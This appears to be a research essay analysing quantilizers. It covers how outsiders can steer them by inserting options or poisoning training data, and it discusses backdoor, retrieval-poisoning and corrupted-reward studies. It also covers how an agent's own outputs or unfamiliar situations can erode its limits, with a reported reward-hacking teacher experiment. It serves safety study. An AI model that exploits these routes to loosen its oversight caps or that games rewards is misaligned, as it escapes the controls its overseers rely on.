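| Fixed-cap rule, with a harmless default | Holds | Holds | Fails | 1/q, relative to μ |

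## How far an outsider who alters the base distribution can steer the choice

A quantilizer's cost guarantee is relative to its base distribution, so it matters who supplies that distribution. Often a lot of people do. A log of recorded choices may contain entries from strangers, and much of the text behind a language model comes from the open web. Suppose an outsider controls a share ε of the base distribution and has a fair idea of how the proxy ranks options, but can't touch q, the proxy or anyone else's entries. If R is the distribution of the outsider's own entries, the quantilizer works from

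D′ = (1 − ε)D + εR

instead of D. R can be one new option, a heap of junk, or more copies of something already there.

### The ε/q limit

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of options. It equals the total probability lost by the options that become less likely when one distribution is changed into the other. The outsider moves D by a total variation distance of at most ε, because each option x loses at most εD(x), and these amounts sum to ε over all options.

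Let Q be the quantilizer's choice probabilities under D, and Q′ those under D′. If D and D′ are at most ε apart, and the quantilizer always orders tied options the same way, then Q and Q′ are at most ε/q apart.

For the proof, call the lowest-ranked option that a quantilizer can pick its last option. One of Q and Q′ reaches at least as far down the ranking as the other. Either its last option ranks lower, or both have the same last option and it gives that option at least as much probability. Suppose this is Q′ (if it is Q, swap the names). Now take any option x that is more likely under Q than under Q′. It must rank above the last option of Q′, so its probability under Q′ is its full cap, D′(x)/q. Its probability under Q is at most D(x)/q. Therefore

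Q(x) − Q′(x) ≤ (D(x) − D′(x))/q.

When we sum both sides over all such options, the left side is the distance between Q and Q′. The right side is at most 1/q times the distance between D and D′, and so at most ε/q.

Small changes can reach this limit. In the five-option example with q = 0.4, moving 0.1 of base probability from e to a changes the probabilities of choosing a and b from 0.5 each to 0.75 and 0.25. This shift of 0.25 equals the limit, 0.1/0.4.

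The condition about ties is necessary. Suppose a and b tie, each has a base probability of 0.5, and q = 0.5. If the order of tied options were not fixed, a quantilizer could always pick a today and always pick b tomorrow, with no change in D. Dividing the leftover probability among tied options in proportion to their base probability also preserves the limit.

The limit also covers tampering with scores. We can treat the same option at its old and new scores as two different options. Changing the scores of options with a total base probability of ε then moves ε from old options to new ones, so the choice moves by at most ε/q.

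### Insertion is cheap and dilution is expensive

With q = 0.01, a new option that the proxy ranks first needs a 0.001 share of the base distribution for the quantilizer to choose it 10 per cent of the time. Over ten separate choices, the chance that the quantilizer chooses it at least once is 65 per cent. If the option's share equals q, the outsider fully controls the choice. An option with a share of 0.001 can rank below first and still be chosen 10 per cent of the time, as long as no more than about 0.9 per cent of the original distribution ranks above it.

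The outsider may not need a new option either. They can add records of the option that already has the highest proxy score, and once its base probability reaches q, the quantilizer always picks it. A 0.01-quantilizer therefore becomes a maximizer when that option makes up one per cent of the records, which brings back the problem the randomness was meant to prevent. This could happen without malice, for instance if a high-scoring trick became popular among the people whose choices are logged.

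Small datasets are especially easy to manipulate. The top hundredth of Carey's 380 pinball recordings contains fewer than four recordings. If someone added one recording with a higher proxy score than the rest, an exact 0.01-quantilizer would pick it about 26 per cent of the time. If they added four, it would always pick one of those four.

Dilution is a much weaker attack. To make the quantilizer able to choose an option that has a share G of the original distribution ranked above it, an outsider must add enough junk to make up more than 1 − q/G of the new distribution. For the median option and q = 0.01, that means more than 98 per cent. The table gives the share of junk needed for several aims, and the number of entries an outsider would have to add to an honest log of 100,000.

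| Aim, with q = 0.01 | Share needed | Entries to add |
|---|---|---|
| New top option chosen 10 per cent of the time | 0.1% | 100 |
| New top option always chosen | 1% | 1,010 |
| Let in an option with 2 per cent above it | over 50% | over 100,000 |
| Let in an option with 10 per cent above it | over 90% | over 900,000 |
| Let in the median option | over 98% | over 4,900,000 |

The last three rows also apply to an outsider who wants the quantilizer to choose one particular mediocre option and adds entries only for that option. However common the target becomes, it stays below the cutoff until the better options' combined share falls below q. An outsider who can rewrite other people's records can convert records of the better options directly, so reaching the median takes a little over 49 per cent of the log instead of 98.

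A smaller q makes insertion easier and dilution harder. At q = 0.1, the quantilizer chooses a new top option with the 0.1 per cent share in the first row only 1 per cent of the time, but it can choose the original median option once junk exceeds 80 per cent of the base distribution.

For most outsiders, then, the use of dilution is sabotage. Suppose proxy utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a share ε of junk, the quantilizer's average score is

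1 − q/(2(1 − ε)),

as long as ε is at most 1 − q. For q = 0.1, the average is 0.95 with no junk and 0.90 when half of D is junk. It takes 80 per cent junk to bring it down to 0.75. Until the quantilizer starts picking the junk itself, dilution moves the choice by at most ε in total variation, whereas insertion can move it by ε/q, which is 100 times as much for a 0.01-quantilizer.

The independence conditions suggest the reverse of this ordering. Dilution can break all three, while inserting a new best option breaks only Luce independence, which is the strongest condition and the one whose violation is easiest to excuse. Yet insertion is the attack that gives an outsider real control. Someone who checked a quantilizer for violations of regularity would detect the junk options added by dilution but miss the inserted best option.

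### What becomes of the cost guarantee

Taylor's proof works for any base distribution, so the guarantee still holds relative to D′. The trouble is that the designer chose q with D in mind. The average hidden cost of sampling from the altered distribution is

(1 − ε) × (average cost under D) + ε × (average cost under R).

Suppose the average cost under D is 1 and q = 0.01, so the designer expects a cost of at most 100. An outsider then inserts a top-ranked option with a cost of 10,000 and a share of 0.001. The average cost under the altered distribution D′ is 0.999 + 10, or about 11, so the limit rises to about 1,100. The quantilizer picks the new option a tenth of the time, so its average cost is at least 1,000.

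This amounts to raising k in Carey's bound from 1 to about 11. A designer who still assumes k = 1 will rely on a limit that the system has exceeded tenfold.

No multiple of the original cost could replace the old limit, because the inserted option can be as harmful as the outsider likes. If the designer knows that no option costs more than some amount C, however, the expected cost is at most

(average cost under D + εC)/q.

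A little contamination does little damage when C is moderate, as in a program that recommends films. When the worst option is a catastrophe, εC can far exceed the original average even for a tiny ε, and dividing by q increases it further. In the example, a maximizer would still do worse than the quantilizer, because it would lose 10,000 every time.

### The same attack on other rules

The next table gives the probability of choosing an inserted option that ranks first. The honest options are numerous, and their proxy utilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The softmax rule uses β = 100, which makes an option at the top of the honest range about 100 times as likely, relative to its base probability, as an average honest option. This factor matches the cap of the 0.01-quantilizer.

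| Rule | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying D | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| Best-of-100 | 0.095 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Softmax, inserted utility 1 | 0.091 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Softmax, inserted utility 1.1 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |
| Maximizer | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Best-of-n picks the inserted option unless every draw misses it, which gives a probability of 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. No attack with share ε can move its choice more than this, because the outsider has no influence when all n draws come from the unaltered part of the base distribution. Best-of-100 is therefore a little harder to steer than the 0.01-quantilizer, and it never gives the outsider complete control.

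Softmax limits the outsider's influence when their option barely beats the honest ones. But if the option scores 1.1 instead of 1, its weight is multiplied by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and a share of one in a thousand gives the outsider almost full control. The margin makes no difference to the quantilizer or best-of-n, which use only the ranking.

A rule can satisfy an independence condition and still be easier to steer than a quantilizer. The maximizer satisfies contraction consistency and regularity, yet an outsider can control it with a single entry, however small its share. Softmax with a fixed β satisfies all three conditions and can amplify an inserted option by far more than 1/q. The independence conditions restrict how choices on different menus relate to each other, but they don't limit how much probability a new option can receive.

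The fixed-cap rule can resist both attacks if its reference measure μ was set before the outsider had access. A new option then has no weight in μ, so its cap is zero, and adding junk doesn't lower the caps of other options. If the outsider can alter a share ε of μ, an inserted top option receives ε/q as before.

### Corrupted rewards

An early result related to the ε/q limit comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents whose observed reward is wrong in some states. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

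Their quantilizer explores until it has visited all N states. It then picks at random one of the states with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and at most k states are corrupt, though these can be the worst ones possible. The theorem also assumes that good states are common, in the sense that for any δ, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states have a true reward of δ or more.

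At least (1 − δ)N states therefore pass the threshold, and at most k of them are worthless. The agent lands on an honest one with probability at least 1 − k/((1 − δ)N), and then gets at least δ at every step. The product of these two numbers is largest when δ = 1 − √(k/N), which gives an average reward of at least

(1 − √(k/N))².

If 0.1 per cent of the states are corrupt, the quantilizer's true reward is at least about 0.94, so it falls short of the best possible result by at most about 0.06. Everitt and colleagues show that under the same assumptions an agent that maximizes observed reward can lose almost everything, because one corrupt state is enough to attract it. An agent that tries to infer the true rewards can lose just as much if it cannot tell which states are corrupt.

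Here 1 − δ corresponds to q and k/N to ε, so the chance of landing on a corrupt state is at most ε/q. A higher δ makes the agent stricter, so it gets better honest states but is more likely to end up in a corrupt one.

A designer who expects contamination faces the same compromise when setting q. Suppose the proxy scores honest options accurately, their utilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and an outsider with a share of 0.001 inserts worthless options that the proxy ranks first. A 0.01-quantilizer then averages a true value of 0.90, and a 0.1-quantilizer averages 0.94. The best q is close to √(2ε), about 0.045, which gives an average of 0.956. Without contamination, a smaller q would always be better in this example.

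Everitt and colleagues set the threshold at a fixed reward rather than a share of a base distribution. Adding bad states can't lower this threshold, so dilution only makes their agent search longer. Good states protect the agent from corrupt ones by outnumbering them.

They also give an example in which softmax fails. There are two states, an honest one with a reward just below 1 and a corrupt one with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One action leads to the honest state and a great many lead to the corrupt one. Softmax spreads its choice over actions, so it spends nearly all its time in the corrupt state. Their quantilizer does better partly because it spreads its choice over states, picking each half the time. A quantilizer with equal base probability on every action would do about as badly as softmax, because each duplicate action leading to the corrupt state would make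 that state more likely.

In the experiment, an agent moved around a grid with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9 each. Empty tiles had a true reward of 0.1. The experiment compared the quantilizer at three thresholds with Q-learning, a standard method that learns to maximize observed reward, and with a softmax version of Q-learning. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps.

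| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

All three thresholds keep the same tiles, the goals and the corrupt one, so picking evenly among these tiles should earn an average of 0.45 with one goal, 0.6 with two and 0.72 with four. The results for two and four goals are close to these averages. With one goal, the two higher thresholds earned far less than 0.45. Results varied widely between runs in every setting, with standard deviations of up to 0.45.

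The corrupt tile was only 4 per cent of the grid, but with a single goal it was half of what passed the threshold, because the grid lacked the many good states that the theorem assumes. When almost no honest options pass the threshold, the share of corruption among *all* the options is a poor guide to the chance of choosing a corrupt one.

### Poisoned training data

If D comes from a language model, the outsider changes it indirectly, by planting text where a developer may collect it for training. Researchers call this data poisoning. The ε in the limit is then the resulting change in the model's probabilities, which can be much larger or smaller than the planted text's share of the training data.

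Untargeted poisoning resembles dilution. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with a controlled share of corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of the poisoned share, with a non-integer exponent that changed with the model's size and the amount of training.

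That surprised them because, as they prove, a smooth training objective should generally make the damage grow with the square of the share. A small shift away from the best setting of a model's parameters doesn't change the objective to first order. In the example with evenly spread utilities, however, dilution lowers a quantilizer's average score by (q/2) × ε/(1 − ε), which is roughly proportional to ε when ε is small. The quantilizer doesn't start at the maximum of the proxy, so even a small push down the ranking lowers its score to first order.

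Targeted poison works differently, because the agent chooses in a particular situation and only the data relevant to that situation shape its options there. Let s be the fraction of clean data that concerns the situation, and suppose the outsider plants everything there. If D simply copies the frequencies in the data, the poison's local share is

ε/(ε + (1 − ε)s),

where ε is now its share of all the data. If the situation accounts for one clean record in a million and so does the poison, the local share is already a half. To control a 0.01-quantilizer in that situation by insertion, the outsider needs a local share of 1 per cent, or about one record in a hundred million overall. Even dilution becomes affordable. Bringing in the median option takes a local share of 98 per cent, which is about 0.005 per cent of all the data.

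*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest data-poisoning experiment so far. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents were designed to teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

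The largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the attack worked almost equally well on them. This is consistent with the attack depending on the planted documents' share of the text that contains the trigger, since ordinary text about other things doesn't change that share. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset some of the dilution. When they poisoned the later stage of training in which a model learns to refuse harmful requests, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 also had little effect on how often the attack succeeded.

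Producing gibberish after a rare phrase is very different from producing a plan that an agent would carry out. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result extends to larger models or more harmful behaviors, and that earlier work found attacks on code and safety training harder to achieve. It also argues that the main obstacle for attackers is getting documents into the training data at all, rather than getting in enough of them. Further training on clean text weakened the effect in some experiments.

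An outsider can steer a system that looks up documents when it receives a question by altering even less. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, cites an attack that succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time with five planted documents per question. Such a system retrieves only a handful of documents for each answer, so five can be most of the material it uses, however large the collection.

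Outsiders can also reach the training data, according to Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They simulated what would happen to text posted in public comment sections. About 3.4 per cent of the web pages they sampled had comments. Most of the planted text survived when software extracted the pages' contents, but filters then removed most of these pages. About 0.13 per cent of all pages would still carry planted text into a training set, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of one large open collection.

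They then trained models on data that included text favoring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Without this poison, their largest model preferred the favored company's answer in 52.5 per cent of the test questions. With poison making up 0.001 per cent of the training text, this rose to 63.7 per cent, and a hundred times as much poison raised it only to 71.5 per cent. These scores measure how often the model rates one answer as more likely than another, so they don't translate directly into a distance between base distributions. Still, a very small share of poisoned text can clearly matter a good deal on a narrow question, and adding more soon has much less effect.

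Most of the effect disappeared when Graf and colleagues trained the models further to follow instructions, using unpoisoned data. The largest model then preferred the favored company 54.0 per cent of the time at the highest dose, against 51.3 per cent without poison. An outsider would have much less influence if the designer took D from such a model instead of the raw one. The protection may be weaker in languages with little text online, because Graf and colleagues expect that poison could more easily saturate the text available in them.

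The same arithmetic applies when there is no outsider. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers using a language model's descriptions of what a good and capable person would do as D. The model might occasionally write the plan of a deceptive AI posing as such a person. If such plans make up one answer in a thousand and the proxy ranks them first, a 0.01-quantilizer picks one a tenth of the time. A commenter on the post thinks an unsafe training distribution is a more important weakness than the statistical trade-off between safety and stricter filtering. Changing q affects how strongly the quantilizer amplifies these plans, but removing them requires a better D.

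## What happens when the agent's own choices feed its base distribution

An agent can change its base distribution without outside help. If D comes from records of recent behavior, and some of those records are of the agent's own choices or of people copying them, each choice helps set the caps on the next one.

Developers often build such a loop on purpose. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, traces a line of methods, beginning with STaR, in which a language model trains on its own output. The loop can also form by accident. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) describes how the image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request. Users pick one to enlarge, and a public training dataset contains only the enlarged pictures. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills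 in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) points out that the web text used to train GPT-3.5 already included text that people had produced with GPT-3 and chosen to share.

Excluding all machine-written text wouldn't fully break the feedback loop, because people pick up machines' habits. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that writing with a language model changes people's tone and vocabulary, and that a biased writing assistant shifts its users' opinions.

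### Selecting from a selection

Suppose a quantilizer with fraction q₁ makes many choices, and those choices become the base distribution for a quantilizer with fraction q₂ and the same proxy. The result is the same as quantilizing the original distribution once with fraction q₁q₂.

This follows from laying the options along a line from best to worst, as before. The first quantilizer keeps the stretch from 0 to q₁ and expands it to length 1, without changing the order. The second keeps the first q₂ of the expanded line, which is the stretch from 0 to q₁q₂ of the original. A single q₁q₂-quantilizer keeps the same stretch, so it cuts an option that straddles the end at the same point. In the five-option example, quantilizing at 0.5 gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Quantilizing that result at 0.5 gives a 0.8 and b 0.2, the same as applying a 0.25-quantilizer to the original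 base distribution.

Six rounds at 10 per cent therefore amount to sampling from the top millionth of the original base distribution. Because q stays at 0.1 throughout, someone who inspects any single round will find an ordinary 0.1-quantilizer.

Other selection rules also compound when repeated. Applying best-of-n to the output of best-of-n is equivalent to best-of-n², and *BOND* (2024) uses this to train a model towards a large n in small steps. Applying softmax for t rounds multiplies β by t.

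Changing the proxy between rounds has limited benefit. If no single option is common, the second round still keeps 1 per cent of the original distribution (a tenth of a tenth) and makes each surviving option 100 times as likely as it was originally. These options are different from the top 1 per cent by either proxy, but they are just as concentrated.

### Recycling part of the distribution

Usually only some of the data comes from the agent. Suppose a share λ of each round's base distribution is the agent's previous output and the rest is the original D. Assume D is continuous, so that no single option has noticeable probability.

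Suppose the agent last sampled from the top p of D. In the next base distribution, those same options hold (1 − λ)p from the original and the whole of λ from the agent's output, in the same proportions as in D. The quantilizer needs only q of this total, so its new effective quantile is

p′ = qp/((1 − λ)p + λ).

With q = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, the effective quantile starts at 10 per cent and falls to 0.01/0.55, or about 1.8 per cent, after one retraining. The next two retrainings reduce it to 0.36 per cent and then 0.07 per cent.

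The long run is easier to see with the formula turned upside down:

1/p′ = (1 − λ)/q + (λ/q)(1/p).

Each round multiplies 1/p by λ/q and adds a constant. If λ is less than q, p settles at (q − λ)/(1 − λ). The same formula applies to inserting a new top option with a share of λ, because the agent's own output sits at the top of the ranking. If λ is at least q, 1/p grows without limit and the agent approaches pure maximization. At λ = q the approach is slow, since 1/p rises by the same amount each round.

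Taylor's cost guarantee still holds in every round relative to *that round's* base distribution, but the limit relative to the original D is 1/p. The table gives this limit for q = 0.1.

| Recycled share λ | At the start | After 1 retraining | After 2 | After 5 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 14.5 | 16.8 | 18.7 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 19 | 28 | 55 | No limit |
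| 0.5 | 10 | 55 | 280 | 35,155 | No limit |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | No limit |

These are worst cases. If the highest-ranked options happen to be harmless, the actual cost could even fall.

A designer who knows λ can compensate by raising q. Ending up at the top 10 per cent requires a q of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145 when 5 per cent of the data is recycled, and 0.55 when half of it is. But λ is hard to know, particularly when some of the recycled data comes from people who have taken up the agent's habits.

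Ferbach and colleagues found the same threshold for a different rule. In their model, a person picks one of K generated samples, with better samples more likely to win, and the picks join a fixed reference dataset for the next round of training. They prove that the model stays within a fixed KL divergence of the reference if picks make up less than 1/K of the combined data (a ratio of picks to reference data below 1/(K − 1)). Picking one of K can multiply a sample's probability by at most K, so 1/K corresponds to q. For Midjourney, which shows users four pictures at a time, the threshold would be a quarter.

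Keeping all the old human data in the log slows the growth of the agent's share, but that share eventually passes q, whatever q is. Suppose each round adds new records of the agent's choices equal to a tenth of the original log, and nobody deletes anything. With q = 0.1, the effective quantile is 5.5 per cent after the first addition and about 0.09 per cent after the tenth, when the agent's records make up half of the log.

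### Evidence from repeated training

The experiments closest to the model use images. Ferbach and colleagues began with a generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In each round they generated 50,000 images, kept 2,500 by a rule that favored airplanes, and retrained the generator on those. Within ten rounds the output was nearly all airplanes. When they instead favored images that a classifier was confident about, which has no obvious connection to class, some classes still crowded out others. Retraining on a mix of one third synthetic and two thirds real images kept the classes roughly balanced while the score still rose.

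Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, repeated this setup with several competing preferences, choosing one at random for each selection. They measured variety by entropy, which is 2.30 when all ten classes are equally common and 0 when only one remains. Entropy was 0.03 with a single preference, 1.10 with two equally frequent preferences, and 1.69 with five. But when one of two preferences governed 70 per cent or more of selections, entropy stayed below 0.12. Using several proxies can therefore preserve variety, but it doesn't restore the cost guarantee, because the model still concentrates on high-scoring outputs, though in several groups instead of one.

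Corrêa and colleagues tested a case where the loop is useful. They gave Qwen3 4B, a small language model, 1,000 planning puzzles in each of three domains, kept the solutions that a checking program accepted, and fine-tuned the model on them. After five generations, the number of puzzles solved had risen by 196 per cent in two domains and 401 per cent in the third. Selection accounted for most of the gain. In the block-stacking domain, the number of solved puzzles rose from 52 to 154 with selection and to 79 without it, even though the model trained without selection had 4,017 solutions to learn from and the other had 356.

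This departs from the idealized model in two ways. Progress slowed after about three generations, as expected with a pass/fail proxy, which can't rank one correct solution above another (the rule for choosing among several correct solutions to the same puzzle favored the shortest). More importantly, later generations found much longer plans than the original model usually did. An exact quantilizer can only reweight options already in D, and after any number of rounds it gives an option at most 1/p times its original probability. A trained network generalizes, so practice on easy puzzles can raise the probability of hard solutions that it almost never produced before. The limits in the table therefore don't apply to a trained network, and the true figure could be higher.

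The checking program in that experiment was a good measure of what the researchers wanted. Corrêa and colleagues warn that in wider use, the measure is whatever leads people to keep and share an output. They prove that training on the accepted outputs is a form of reinforcement learning with that measure as a hidden reward. Nobody wrote this reward down, and it may conflict with safety training.

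OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case of this kind in production. A reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality also favored answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins. That personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. The habit then spread to answers without the personality, and OpenAI found many examples in the data it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. OpenAI describes a loop in which answers with the habit are rewarded, the model produces more of them, and some of these become training data. The account doesn't separate the effect of training on the model's own answers from ordinary spillover during training, so it shows that the loop exists in practice but not how strong it is.

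Wei and colleagues add users to the model. The users' tastes drift towards whatever the generator produces, while the generator trains on what they pick. Without outside reference data, any output with a large enough head start can displace all the others, and users come to prefer it. If a large enough share of the data is reference data, the system settles into the same balance from every starting point. A quantilizer's proxy and base distribution would shift together if both came from the same people, so the agent might converge on an option that the proxy first ranked far from the top.

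### Unfamiliar situations

An agent can also weaken its limits without retraining. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study an agent that maximizes reward while staying within a KL budget of an imitator, a model that predicts what a trusted person would do. They argue that a good imitator has to allow for behavior that isn't in its data. It can give such behavior almost no probability in a situation where its data show a person thousands of times, but not in a situation unlike any in its data.

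A crude imitator might use Laplace's rule to estimate the chance of an act as (times seen + 1)/(occasions + 2). After 10,000 occasions without the act, the estimate is about 0.0001. A 0.01-quantilizer can take an act with at most 100 times its base probability, so its cap on this act is about 1 per cent. With no occasions on record, the estimate is 1/2, which puts the cap above 1, so it doesn't restrict the act at all.

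Cohen and colleagues prove a version for an ideal imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about the person and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Any hypothesis that has predicted well so far can be altered to say that, after some event that has never happened, the person will switch to pursuing high reward by any means. This makes the program longer by Δ bits, where Δ depends mainly on how hard it is to describe the event and the reward. Past data can't distinguish the two versions because they have made identical predictions, so the altered one keeps at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. An agent that waits for the event, or brings it about, can then follow the reward-seeking policy with a KL divergence of only roughly Δ bits from the imitator. More training data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

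They tested for the effect in Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher and was rewarded for positive sentiment in the replies of a student, played by the unmodified Mixtral. Mixtral also served as the imitator, and the agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and reliably earned half the maximum reward. The first silences used up much of the budget, but after a few of them the imitator predicted more silence, so further silences used almost none of it. A language model acting as judge preferred the original Mixtral's teaching 89 per cent of the time.

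The base model stayed the same throughout this experiment, but the conversation it was continuing changed, and the agent had written part of that conversation. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the test confirms only part of their argument, since silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward.

How much of this applies to a quantilizer depends on whether it chooses among whole plans or single steps. If it chooses once, among plans for the whole conversation, a 0.01-quantilizer can depart from its base distribution by at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, which is less than half of the smaller budget. A behavior with a weight of 2^−20 would get a probability of at most about one in 10,000. But if it quantilizes every step separately, the limit applies to each step, and the departures can add up. Five steps at q = 0.01 can make a particular sequence 10 billion times as likely as under D,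 and the agent may need only one odd step before the imitator starts to predict more of them.

### Whether a quantilizer would do this on purpose

If the proxy covers only the result of the present choice, a quantilizer gains nothing from having looser limits on its later choices. Its choices still feed into its base distribution as a side effect.

If the proxy counts later results, however, plans that fill the records with the agent's own work or lead it into unfamiliar territory rank higher than they otherwise would. Such plans make next year's quantilizer select harder, which will probably raise next year's profits as measured by the proxy. As long as the base distribution stays human, the cap keeps these plans rare, just as it keeps a quantilizer from building a maximizer.

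Recycling can remove this protection quickly. If one human plan in a thousand has this effect and the proxy ranks those plans first, a 0.01-quantilizer picks such a plan 10 per cent of the time. If the next base distribution is half human plans and half the agent's output, such plans make up 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.1, or about 5 per cent of it. That is more than q, which is 1 per cent, so from then on the quantilizer picks only such plans.

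### What freezing the base distribution prevents

The obvious precaution is to fix D before the agent acts and never update it. This sets λ to zero, so the limit on a single choice stays at 1/q no matter how many rounds follow.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, offer some experimental support. They trained a small language model over four rounds, relearning the proxy each time from fresh comparisons judged by a larger model instead of humans. Restarting every round from the same original model was the most robust choice, followed by starting from a blend of old and new models. Continuing from the latest model did worst. Once that model had overfitted to the proxy, it failed to recover, and its average true score never rose above zero in the last two rounds. These systems aren't quantilizers, and Wolf and colleagues note that constant restarting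 also limits how much the model can improve.

Freezing the base distribution also has drawbacks. A model of what people did in 2026 gives no weight to tools that appear in 2028, and its data may already include the output of earlier AI systems. The proxy can still drift if it comes from people whose tastes the agent is changing. Freezing also doesn't help in unfamiliar situations, because the model's predictions of what people would do in them are still guesses. The base was frozen throughout the silent teacher example.

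For that last problem, Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the trusted person and gives each act the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one hypothesis gives an act 0.3 and another gives it 0.001, the act gets 0.001. These minimums usually sum to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

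A quantilizer can use this idea by capping the probability of each option x at m(x)/q, where m(x) is the minimum for x. If the true description of the person is among the plausible hypotheses, m(x) is never higher than the person's real probability of choosing x, so the expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the real person, even in a new situation. The quantilizer would also need help less often than the imitator does. Its caps add up to at least 1 whenever the minimums add up to at least q, so a 0.01-quantilizer has to ask for help only when the hypotheses disagree about nearly everything. No one yet has a practical way to compute such minimums for a large model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a step towards it, but they hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, since all the models might leave out the same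 possibility.

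## Whether the inconsistency can be turned into a money pump

An outsider who can move a quantilizer's cutoff may want to make money from it. Philosophers call one way of profiting from an inconsistent agent a money pump, and many take it as proof that the agent's preferences are irrational. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) opens with a professor who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. A dean who knows this charges the professor $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The professor ends up with the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can start again.

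Gustafsson defines a money pump more strictly, as a case where an agent pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance which offers it would face. The exploiter can't rely on knowing more than the agent does, because losing to someone better informed isn't necessarily irrational.

### A money pump against breaking contraction consistency

Gustafsson uses money pumps to defend the axioms of expected utility theory. Contraction consistency isn't one of those axioms, but it is closely related to them. *Choice via Dual Ownership* (2026) notes that no fixed preference ordering can explain choices that violate it. Gustafsson's argument against cyclic preferences is also easy to adapt to contraction consistency.

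Morgenbesser's diner picks apple pie over blueberry but switches to blueberry if there is also cherry. After the diner orders apple, the waiter mentions the cherry pie and offers a free exchange, so the diner switches to blueberry. The waiter then says the cherry has run out and offers the apple again for ten cents. The diner pays, because the choice is again between only apple and blueberry.

This works only on someone who doesn't look ahead. A diner who knew the waiter's whole plan could see that switching leads to buying back the apple, and could refuse to switch. Gustafsson answers the same objection in the professor's case by having the exploiter ask for money at the start. Likewise, before mentioning cherry, the waiter offers to serve the apple immediately for an extra ten cents. The diner knows that refusing means seeing all three pies and picking blueberry, so the choice is between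 blueberry and a slightly more expensive apple, and the diner pays. But the diner could have had the apple without paying extra by refusing the offer and then sticking with apple.

A similar offer works against every violation by a chooser who always picks a single option. Suppose someone picks x from a large menu but y from a smaller menu that also contains x. If they would pick y from the pair {x, y}, the exploiter threatens to present the large menu. If they would pick x, the exploiter threatens to present the smaller one. Either way, the chooser foresees getting the option they would reject from the pair and pays a little to avoid it.

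The argument rests on the six premises that Gustafsson lists for cyclic preferences:

- The agent predicts its own later choices and takes them into account now.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free.
- Anyone who prefers one thing to another would give up at least some small amount to get it.
- Only what the agent can still reach matters to a choice, and not what it passed up earlier.
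- The sequence of offers is possible.
- If a set of preferences forces an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational everywhere, however unlikely the situation is.

The adapted version also needs the assumption that the diner's first decision is a choice from a menu of two pies, the more expensive apple and the blueberry. A diner whose preferences depend on the menu might instead count every pie that could still be offered as part of the menu. That diner would want blueberry from the start, refuse the waiter's offer and pay nothing.

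*There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that money-pump arguments in general depend on substantive assumptions that might be false. *On money pumps* (Cubitt and Sugden, 2001) also shows that behavior can violate all the standard consistency assumptions and still be invulnerable to money pumps.

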